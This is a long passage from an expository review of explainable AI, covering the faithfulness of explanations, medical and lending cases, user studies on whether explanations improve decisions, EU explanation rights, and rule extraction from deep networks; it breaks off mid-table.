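Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the method assigns no blame to either. Similarly, applicant 8 in the loan model meets none of the conditions, and no single change would get her approved, so the method would give her no reasons.

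Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule, but they argue that a lender using Shapley values must justify using shares of responsibility to choose which reasons applicants see, and must explain how the resulting notice helps applicants find the changes or errors that matter.

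## From what a model learned to what is true of the world, 2019 to 2026

A faithful explanation of the lender's model shows a refused applicant what the model relied on, but not whether people with high debt really repay less often, or whether paying off her debt would make her more likely to repay a loan. Scientists who explain their models usually want to learn such facts about the world. Murdoch and colleagues had the same aim in 2019 when they defined interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data".

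### Two kinds of accuracy and an audience

Their framework requires predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy (roughly, faithfulness) and relevancy. A good average isn't enough for predictive accuracy, because a model can be much less accurate for one group of cases or change a lot when trained on slightly less data. An explanation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem. A patient, a doctor and a biologist may want different explanations of the same genetic model, though these should be consistent.

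An explanation can be wrong about the world because the model is wrong or because the explanation misdescribes the model. Suppose a model uses 100 features and has learned the right direction of effect for 90 of them, and an explanation reports the model's direction correctly for 90. If the two sets of ten mistakes don't overlap, the explanation is right about the world for only 80 features. If the mistakes are independent, it is right for about 82, because the two sets will typically share one feature, where the mistakes cancel out. If both sets involve the same ten features, the explanation is right about the world for all 100, although it misdescribes the model on ten.

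This last possibility is a problem for anyone who checks explanations against expert knowledge, because an explanation that hides the model's mistakes can pass the check. Oh and Jin make the related point that comparing an explanation with outside annotations tests its faithfulness only if the model already tracks the phenomenon.

Murdoch and colleagues recommend checking explanations by other means, such as a further experiment, especially when predictive or descriptive accuracy is low. Researchers can also train a model on artificial data with known relationships and check whether the explanation recovers them, or compare explanations with earlier findings. In one of the framework's examples, biologists extracted interactions between genes in fruit fly embryos from random forests, with 80% accuracy.

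### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system learned if-then rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule reflected a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others.

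Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care but 20% would die at home, and that a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients is right about the patients in the data, who received intensive care, but the hospital would use it to send home people who would then have a 20% risk. Lipton points out that using the model this way would change the patients' treatment and so invalidate its predictions.

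Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use on real patients. They knew several ways to correct the networks' predictions for asthma, such as retraining without that feature, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for instance, a network might have recommended sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

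Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with an additive model that is interpretable by design. The model had the highest AUC of the five they compared (0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest), and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. Its curve for heart rate partly reflected record-keeping, because the dataset listed a heart rate of zero for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or had not been measured.

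People could read this model directly, so its explanation was faithful. The danger came from using a correct account of past patients to decide how to treat new ones. Caruana (2017) wrote that models can hurt patients "because of true patterns in data". The explanation was still valuable, because doctors who already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could recognise the pattern and remove it. Caruana and colleagues were less sure what to conclude when medical knowledge gave no clear answer. For example, the model's risk score jumped at about age 67, which might reflect changes in insurance and activity after retirement, or might be a quirk of the model.

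They also warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the curves. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its features include signs of old age or weak immunity.

Murdoch and colleagues describe a similar dispute in a lawsuit over the use of race in Harvard's admissions. The university's initial logistic regression gave a coefficient of −0.418 for Asian applicants who were not from low-income families. Taken at face value, this means their odds of admission were about a third lower. The plaintiff's expert built on that analysis and concluded that the university used race unfairly, while the university's expert accounted for other variables and found no significant effect. Both sides could read every coefficient, but Murdoch and colleagues object that the coefficients show association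 at best, not causation.

### Copying a network instead of learning from the data

Eshbaugh's insurance experiment shows the risk of using a surrogate to learn about the data. The linear surrogate closely matched the network, but it predicted real costs less well (an R² of 0.67) than a linear model trained directly on those costs (0.78). An analyst who wanted a simple account of what drives insurance costs would have done better to fit a linear model to the data.

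A linear model fitted to a network copies any linear trend in the network's errors, such as overestimating costs more for older people. With enough data, only this can make it do worse than a linear model fitted to the costs themselves. But the gap here is surprisingly large. If all the models had been fitted and scored on the same data, linear trends would account for 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained, and a simple linear correction would raise the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98. Some of the gap may therefore come from chance or from how Eshbaugh fitted the models. The study is small, with three datasets and networks of one or two hidden layers, and it reports no margins of error for the insurance results.

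In another of the paper's experiments, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, fitted a linear surrogate to it, and tested inside and outside that range. The table shows the errors.

| Income group | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
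| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The surrogate had almost the same fidelity in the middle and highest groups, but it predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle group and more accurately in the highest. This reversal is uncertain because the difference in the highest group is only 0.09, and the network's error there has a margin of ±0.07. But the network was clearly much less accurate for these homes, and the fidelity score did not reflect this.

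### Whether perfect accuracy and faithfulness would be enough

Oh and Jin argue that reliability, their term for predictive accuracy, and faithfulness can't together justify a claim about a phenomenon's structure, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Better models and explanations aren't enough, because neither property involves comparing how the model works with how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin support this with three cases, each with a model that agrees with the phenomenon over a wider range than the one before.

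In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detected a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the left and right markers on the images as well as the lungs. Swapping markers between positive and negative images changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps had correctly shown that the networks used the markers. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers helped the networks tell the sources apart. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease. To do that, the researchers needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

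Testing a model at new hospitals can't expose a misleading feature that occurs at all of them. Suppose sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones during X-rays. A model that detects position will then make the same predictions as one that detects disease, however many hospitals provide data. To tell the two models apart, researchers need an X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They could, for example, edit an image or find a ward that puts all its patients in the same position, but to do either they already need to know something about the disease or about hospital practice.

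In the final case, the model is right about every input. Suppose people repay the lender exactly when they meet at least two of its three conditions. One possible mechanism is that each condition adds to their savings, and two additions are enough to survive a bad year. Another is that there are three ways to recover from a bad year, each requiring a different pair of conditions. A network with one unit that counts conditions resembles the first mechanism, and a network with a hidden unit for each pair resembles the second. Both networks predict every repayment correctly, and a faithful explanation could describe either. A lender that had trained only one network would have perfect scores whether or not that network resembled the real mechanism, so the lender could be right about the mechanism only by luck.

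A developer could instead build known causes into the model, and a faithful explanation would then describe some of the phenomenon's real structure. Oh and Jin reply that this structure would come from the developer's assumptions, not from what the model learned. They apply the same reasoning to circuit analysis, which reveals more than feature attribution, but only about the network.

Their conclusion is more convincing for mechanisms than for the effects of changing an input. A model that was right about every input, including deliberately changed ones, would correctly predict the results of those changes. The lender could then know that paying off applicant 5's debt would lead her to repay, without knowing why. Ordinary tests don't establish this reliability, because they use data from people whose circumstances nobody deliberately changed. The pneumonia model passed such tests but would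 still have been wrong about asthma patients sent home.

### Possible explanations and reliable predictions

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) takes a more hopeful view, based on a model that the economist Thomas Schelling used to study segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a board, and a counter moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though being in the minority isn't enough to make a counter move. The model provides a how-possibly explanation because it shows that mild individual preferences could produce segregation. A how-actually explanation would need evidence that they did so in a real city, which the model doesn't provide. Researchers found limited evidence of this only years later.

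People understood how Schelling's model worked, but in those years they lacked evidence connecting it to real cities. Sullivan calls this problem link uncertainty and argues that it limits what people can learn from neural networks more than the networks' complexity does. *Do ML models represent their targets?* (Sullivan, 2024) adds that machine-learning models, like highly simplified toy models, can be useful to science without resembling what they model.

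Oh and Jin agree that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but say that even this requires outside support, such as an established theory or a way to test the idea. The two positions are therefore close, but the comparison with Schelling is limited because his model has an explicit mechanism, whereas a neural network needs a post-hoc explanation to suggest one. If that explanation is unfaithful, the network's accurate predictions are not evidence for the hypothesis. An experiment could still show that the hypothesis is true, as it could for a guess.

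Durán (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output even if nobody can show how the algorithm works inside. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. If a reliable model predicts that a patient has a low risk of dying, a doctor may reasonably believe it. But they deny that the model's reliability justifies a belief about why the risk is low. Even for predictions, people need to know the conditions under which a model has been reliable. The pneumonia models, for example, had proved reliable for patients who received the usual care.

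### Testing explanations in a brain scanner

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, used explanations as hypotheses and then tested them by experiment. Two of the researchers, Singh and Yu, had also worked on the 2019 framework. They wanted to know which topics activate particular parts of the brain, and proceeded in five steps:

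1. Three people listened to 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in small volumes of the brain called voxels.
2. For each voxel, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts its activity from a language model's internal response to the same stories.
3. They found the short phrases with the highest predicted activity, and a language model summarised these in a few words, such as "Food preparation".
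4. The language model wrote sentences on that topic, and the researchers checked that the voxel's model predicted high activity for them.
5. The language model wrote new stories, with each paragraph on the topic for one voxel, and the same three people read them in the scanner.

The fourth step compares the explanation with the model, and the fifth compares it with the brain. The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of these 51 voxels, 41 were more active during their own paragraph than during the others, whereas chance alone would give about half. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels.

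The researchers also studied three brain areas that all respond to places. Stories written for any one of them activated all three, so they looked for topics that would activate one area and not the others. Location names worked for the retrosplenial cortex and, less predictably, unappetising foods worked for the parahippocampal place area. Stories about spatial positions and directions, meant for the occipital place area, still activated all three. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* says that the method "teased the three apart", but the results support this for only two. It also reports that *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the paper.

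A search for new specialised regions in the prefrontal cortex gave uneven results. In one person, 47 of 73 candidate regions responded significantly to their topics, but in another only 21 of 128 did.

Antonello and colleagues concluded that when voxels failed to respond, most failures came from the voxels' models and not from the explanations, because the paragraphs matched their topics and the models predicted high activity for them. In Murdoch and colleagues' terms, the weak point was predictive accuracy, even though Antonello's team had chosen only voxels whose models predicted well. Disagreement between models was a better warning sign, since an explanation was more likely to succeed in the scanner when models built from two different language models ranked phrases similarly for that voxel.

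The experiment supports a causal claim that the original recordings could not, because the researchers chose what people read and then measured the response. It doesn't show that a voxel responds only to the named topic, or that the topic is the best description of what it responds to. One explanation was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues doubt that the brain has an area for birthdays and suggest that the voxel may respond to something more general, such as social gatherings. A story about a wedding could help settle the question.

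## What users were promised and what tests with users found, 2016 to 2026

Scientists can test an explanation with an experiment, as Antonello and colleagues did with brain scans. A doctor who reads a heat map or a customer who reads a refusal letter usually has to act on the explanation without testing it. Researchers have promised these users a lot, and have also run experiments to find out what users get from the explanations.

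### The promises

In 2016, Lipton reviewed the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretable models, and found five:

- Trust: people should be able to rely on a model with good reason.
- Causal insight: a model's patterns should suggest what causes what.
- Transfer: people should be able to tell whether a model will still work when conditions change.
- Useful information: someone making a decision should get more from a model than its bare output.
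- Fair decisions: people should be able to check whether a model discriminates.

Lipton traces all five to a gap between what developers measure and what people want. A hiring model should find productive employees, but it should also be ethical and legal, which a score for predictive accuracy doesn't measure.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, made a similar promise. It launched an explainable AI programme in 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025). The programme aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) adds that developers could use explanations to find faults in their systems, and people affected by a decision could use them to contest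 it.

Researchers still make these promises. Mannocci and colleagues present their 2026 system for diagnosing diabetes partly as a way to build doctors' trust in AI.

Better explanations can't by themselves reveal causes or make a model work in new settings. The explanation of how the pneumonia model treated asthma was faithful to the model, but it would have misled a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home. The other promises depend on how people use explanations, which experiments can measure.

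### Trust and warranted reliance

Lipton points out that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a good record of accuracy should be enough, and explanations would add nothing. A more demanding kind of trust involves knowing which outputs to accept. People's reliance on a model is warranted to the extent that they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

If an AI system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, someone who always follows it also gets 80 right, while someone who follows all its correct answers but overrules half of its mistakes gets 90. An explanation that makes the first person more confident in the system increases their trust, but they still get 80 right.

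Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies of explainability and trust from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.19, which means differences in explainability account for roughly 4% (0.19 squared) of the variation in trust. The correlation varied a lot between studies, and about a quarter of the studies used models that were interpretable by design. Most measured trust with questionnaires, which don't show whether that trust was warranted.

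Clinicians report a more consistent increase in trust. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, covers 33 assessments of clinicians' trust or confidence. Explanations raised it in 24. In one study, trust fell because the explanations highlighted the wrong parts of the image. That could count as a success, since such highlighting gives doctors a reason to doubt the model.

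### Decisions made with an AI system's help

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the best summary of the evidence on whether explanations improve decisions. This meta-analysis combines 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. Some participants had no help, some saw an AI system's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation.

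Haag measures effects in standard deviations. The last column below converts them into the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw explanations did better than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If explanations had no effect, that chance would be 50%.

| People who saw a prediction and an explanation, compared with | Effect | Chance of doing better |
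|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 0.52 | 64% |
| People who saw only the prediction | 0.09 | 53% |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | 51% |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 58% |

The first row combines the benefits of the explanation and the prediction, and the second row shows that nearly all of that combined benefit comes from the prediction. The small effect in the second row may also be an overestimate, because it was largest in the four studies with the most serious weaknesses, such as unclear methods for assigning people to groups, and was not statistically significant in the soundest studies.

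The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag left out studies that gave explanations after a decision to help people with the next one, so the meta-analysis could not detect any benefit that explanations may have for this kind of learning. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research should pay more attention to such learning.

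An earlier experiment helps explain why the average effect is so small. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in most studies where explanations had helped, the AI system was far better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the AI system alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. A human adds something only if the two together are more accurate than either alone.

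Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where the AI system was about as good as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school entrance exam. Some worked alone, some saw the AI system's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words LIME scored as most important. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy that participants could not earn by simply copying the AI system.

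On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer in both cases. These two effects cancel out in overall accuracy. With a system that is right 84% of the time, a gain of 1 percentage point on its correct answers almost balances a loss of 5 points on its mistakes (0.84 × 1 = 0.84, and 0.16 × 5 = 0.80).

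Book reviews were an exception, because explanations of the AI system's answers improved people's accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, so they may have learned to be suspicious.

For some participants, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand. Participants preferred these highlights, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The team also highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the AI system was unsure. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, as intended, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

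Recent experiments have found much the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), language models wrote arguments of varying persuasiveness for an AI system's predictions. The arguments did not improve people's average accuracy, and they increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Persuasive arguments also slowed people's decisions.

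Cau and Spano (2025) found that local explanations improved accuracy when the AI system was right. When it was wrong and unsure, the effect depended on people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy thinking hard. Explanations made people with a low need for cognition less likely to follow the wrong answer, and people with a high need more likely to follow it. A lender that gave all its loan officers the same explanations could therefore help some and mislead others.

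### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

LIME's explanations can be unstable or unfaithful, which might account for these results. The experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) rule out poor explanations as the cause for one task. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some could see exactly how the model worked, while others saw only its predictions.

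Each model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, which gave four groups. The researchers adjusted the models so that both gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference between the groups came from what people saw, not from how good the model was. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

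People who saw the inside of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so users did get the promised understanding from a short, visible model. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature black box reported in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow the model any more closely, even though doing so would have improved their estimates, so questionnaires about confidence evidently can't replace measurements of what people do.

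The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, tested whether people could catch a mistake. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms, so their prediction was much too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the wrong prediction than people who saw a black box, even though the figure explained the mistake. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

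The researchers suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the visible model and the black box almost disappeared. People were also better at correcting the visible model's mistakes in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model.

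Participants saw the models themselves rather than post-hoc explanations. No post-hoc explanation could be more faithful than the model it explains, so improving faithfulness would not be enough to help people notice mistakes. The participants were members of the public working online, and experts might look at an unusual case more carefully.

### Finding faults in a model

Developers have more time and training than most users. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, along with a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a tool that plots the curves of an additive model, which is interpretable by design. The researchers had planted several common faults in the data and asked questions that should have led participants to find them.

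| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions, which participants used to look for improvements | 8 of 11 |
| Someone had filled in missing ages with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features contained the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Someone had grouped working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
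| One kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

The researchers had introduced missing ages only in the records of people with high incomes, so the model's predictions jumped visibly at age 38. Seven of the 11 data scientists still missed the fault. Almost all of them noticed that the data was old, but a data scientist would hardly need an explanation tool to doubt a model trained on data from 1994.

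The study had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped a little or not at all, but it does show how people misused them. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots meant, even with a tutorial. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available, and participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and found the same tendency when they showed them nonsensical explanations, though less often among those with more experience.

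A model can also rely on a spurious cue, a feature that happens to predict the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Using LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues found that their classifier of posts about religion depended on the word "Posting". That word is obviously irrelevant, but it is less obvious what a highlighted patch in an image means.

Adebayo, who led the 2018 tests with random weights, later worked with Muelly and colleagues to study whether people can find a cue they don't already know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), they trained image classifiers on altered pictures, for example by adding a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the youngest patients. They then added the cue to other images, and counted a classifier as relying on it if it switched to the matching answer more than 85%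 of the time.

They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none:

- SmoothGrad's heat maps
- the training images that had most influenced a prediction
- scores from a method called TCAV for how much the classifier depended on concepts that someone had named in advance

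The researchers warned half the participants about possible cues and told the others nothing. No explanation helped the unwarned participants detect that a classifier relied on a cue. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV scores helped, and only for visible cues such as a tag or stripes. A blurred background was harder to detect.

Part of the difficulty is that a heat map can only highlight what is in the image, so if a developer checks X-rays without the tag, no map will show it. In separate measurements, Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which attribution maps appeared to show a normal classifier relying on a cue it did not use.

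*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for how well a method does this. But a method's explanations can differ measurably between a good model and a bad one in ways that are not obvious to a person, who usually sees only one of the two.

The promise of fair decisions has the same problem. An auditor who suspects that a lender's model depends on age can test for it directly, but an auditor with no specific suspicion is in the same position as the participants in Adebayo's study who were not warned.

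### The dispute in medicine

Doctors have good reasons to want explanations, because they are responsible for individual patients and may have to justify their decisions. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current methods offer them a "false hope". They think hospitals would do better to test models thoroughly, on their own patients and elsewhere, than to require explanations.

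One criticism of heat maps is that they show which area of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that area mattered. A bright patch on a chest X-ray may contain both cloudy lung tissue and the outline of the heart, and doctors may assume that the model relied on the feature they would have noticed themselves.

Explaining an output doesn't justify it. "The model refuses everyone who has high debt and a short credit history" can be a true description of a loan model even if every applicant it refuses would have repaid. A doctor therefore can't infer from a faithful explanation that a diagnosis is correct.

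Explanations can still be useful, even though this argument is sound. A doctor who learns that a model relied on a marker at the edge of an X-ray can use medical knowledge to reject the diagnosis. Testing has a similar limitation, since a model that is right for 95% of patients may still be wrong about the next one.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply to these and other critics. They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that the explanations can still help doctors predict how a model will behave, make more accurate decisions, and justify those decisions.

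For the first, they cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. This is plausible, and the apartment experiments found something similar for a simple model. But in those experiments, people who predicted the model better were no better at catching its mistakes.

For the second, Hatherley and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI system's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is the kind of reliance DARPA wanted.

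This shows that explanations can work in medicine, but not that they usually do. Haag's average effect across all fields is close to zero. In the 2026 review of medical imaging, 23 of the 34 studies reported better diagnosis, but many of them compared doctors before and after they received help, so the AI system's prediction may account for most of the improvement. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with "AI-assisted" diagnosis that included SmoothGrad maps, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the maps.

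Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that doctors' decisions became much worse when an AI system gave wrong advice, and that doctors often could not tell wrong advice from right. Explanations often raised trust in good systems and lowered it in poor ones, but occasionally made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice.

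Hatherley and colleagues also object that AI explanations are held to a stricter standard than human ones. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. But a patient can question a doctor further, and the doctor is accountable for the answer. The poor quality of human explanations may also be a reason to rely on them less.

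Their third claim is that explanations help doctors justify decisions when combined with other information, such as how developers tested the system and where it is known to fail. Much of the justification then comes from that other information, and relying on it is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that a stated reason can't reliably guide action if it isn't the real one. Removing the stated obstacle may not change the decision.

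The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since neither thinks an explanation can replace testing. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce overreliance, such as making doctors give their own judgement before seeing the AI system's, and the apartment experiments offer some support for this.

### What European law promises

Doctors can choose whether to use an explanation, but people refused a loan or a contract may have little else to rely on. Two European laws now give these people a right to an explanation.

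Under the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by automated means. Lipton wrote in 2016 that it was unclear what form such an explanation might take, or how anyone could prove it correct. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

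A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated them a poor risk. The Court ruled that such a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

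If the company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The right also covers some credit scores that one company calculates and another uses. The Court had ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

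The second right comes from Article 86 of the AI Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, it also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

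As adopted in 2024, the Act made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for the others. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and people will probably find it hard to use before December 2027.

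### Whether a post-hoc explanation is enough

Neither law names a method. Of the four explanations the lender could give applicant 5, the counterfactual is closest to what the Court suggested. "Had your debt been low, the model would have approved you" describes a change in her data and its result. The lender can also confirm that this is true of the model by running it on the changed data. A complete explanation would also mention the other change that would have led to approval.

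A feature attribution fits less well because it doesn't show which change would have been enough. A surrogate could fail altogether, because the Court's words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness. The earlier surrogate that used age showed that high fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision, which no post-hoc method can provide because that role depends on the organisation as well as the model. An applicant might need to know whether a loan officer saw the model's output and was free to overrule it. A method that examines only the model cannot show this.

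Even a true explanation may not serve the person who receives it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that how useful an explanation is depends largely on whether the person giving it and the person receiving it want the same thing. A developer who explains a model to find its faults wants the explanation to be right, but a lender that explains a refusal may want the applicant to accept it without contesting the decision.

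Such a lender can choose among many explanations, because different methods, settings and reference points give different explanations of the same decision. If its record of applicant 5's credit history contained an error, the lender could compare her with a reference applicant who differs from her only in debt. The explanation would be correct, but it would give her no reason to check the record. Lenders who write refusal notices in the United States have a similar choice.

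The applicant can't detect this from the explanation because she can't query the model or see the alternatives. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are a poor way to achieve the law's aims when interests conflict, and that outsiders would learn more by examining and testing the model directly.

Their argument is weaker for counterfactuals than for attributions, since the applicant could in principle pay off her debt, apply again and see whether the lender had told the truth. But this is slow and expensive, and the lender may have changed its model by then. A rule that required the lender to report every change that would have reversed the decision on its own would also leave it less choice about what to report. Applicant 5 has only two such changes, but applicant 8, who meets none of the conditions, has none, so the lender would have to choose among combinations of changes.

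The Court's procedure for trade secrets offers a partial answer, because it lets an authority or a judge see information that the applicant can't. But it begins only after the applicant has asked for an explanation and disputed what they received. Lipton proposed that an explanation meant for contesting a decision should make claims that can be shown to be false, and come with a way to change the decision if they are. The GDPR provides the second part by giving people the right to contest an automated decision and have a person review it. To use that right well, an applicant still needs to know which of the lender's claims to dispute.

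## Rule extraction from deep networks and transformers, 2016 to 2026

A lender has less room to pick a convenient explanation with a rule that covers every applicant than with a feature attribution. But most rule extraction methods of the 1990s worked on networks with a single hidden layer. Since 2016, researchers have tried to extract rules from deeper networks and, more recently, from parts of language models.

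### What depth does to the rules

A decompositional method, which uses a network's hidden units, can relate the output to the last hidden layer, that layer to the one before it, and so on back to the inputs. Each step gives intermediate rules such as "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, approve". An applicant can't learn anything from this rule until someone replaces the conditions on hidden units with conditions on the inputs.

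Each of these replacements multiplies the number of rules. Suppose each condition on a unit can be replaced by any of three rules from the layer below, each with two conditions. A rule with two conditions then becomes 3 × 3 = 9 rules with four conditions each. Replacing those four conditions in the same way turns each of the nine rules into 3⁴ = 81, for a total of 729. A third replacement gives about 4.8 million rules.

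Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen believed that *DeepRED* (2016) was the first rule extraction method tested on networks with several hidden layers. DeepRED runs the training examples through the network, records each unit's output, and learns a decision tree for every condition in the layer above. It then merges the rules layer by layer and deletes impossible ones, such as "below 0.1 and above 0.2". Deleting these saves a lot of time and memory, but the number of rules can still grow exponentially.

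Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) introduced ECLAIRE in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's decision from that layer's units. It then replaces each rule's conditions as a group, by learning rules that predict directly from the inputs which training examples meet all of them. The numbers of replacement rules therefore add up instead of multiplying, and no replacement has to pass through the other layers.

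The table compares ECLAIRE with an updated version of DeepRED and a pedagogical method, which learns rules only from the network's outputs. Each entry gives the fidelity and, in brackets, the average number of rules.

| Task | Pedagogical | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
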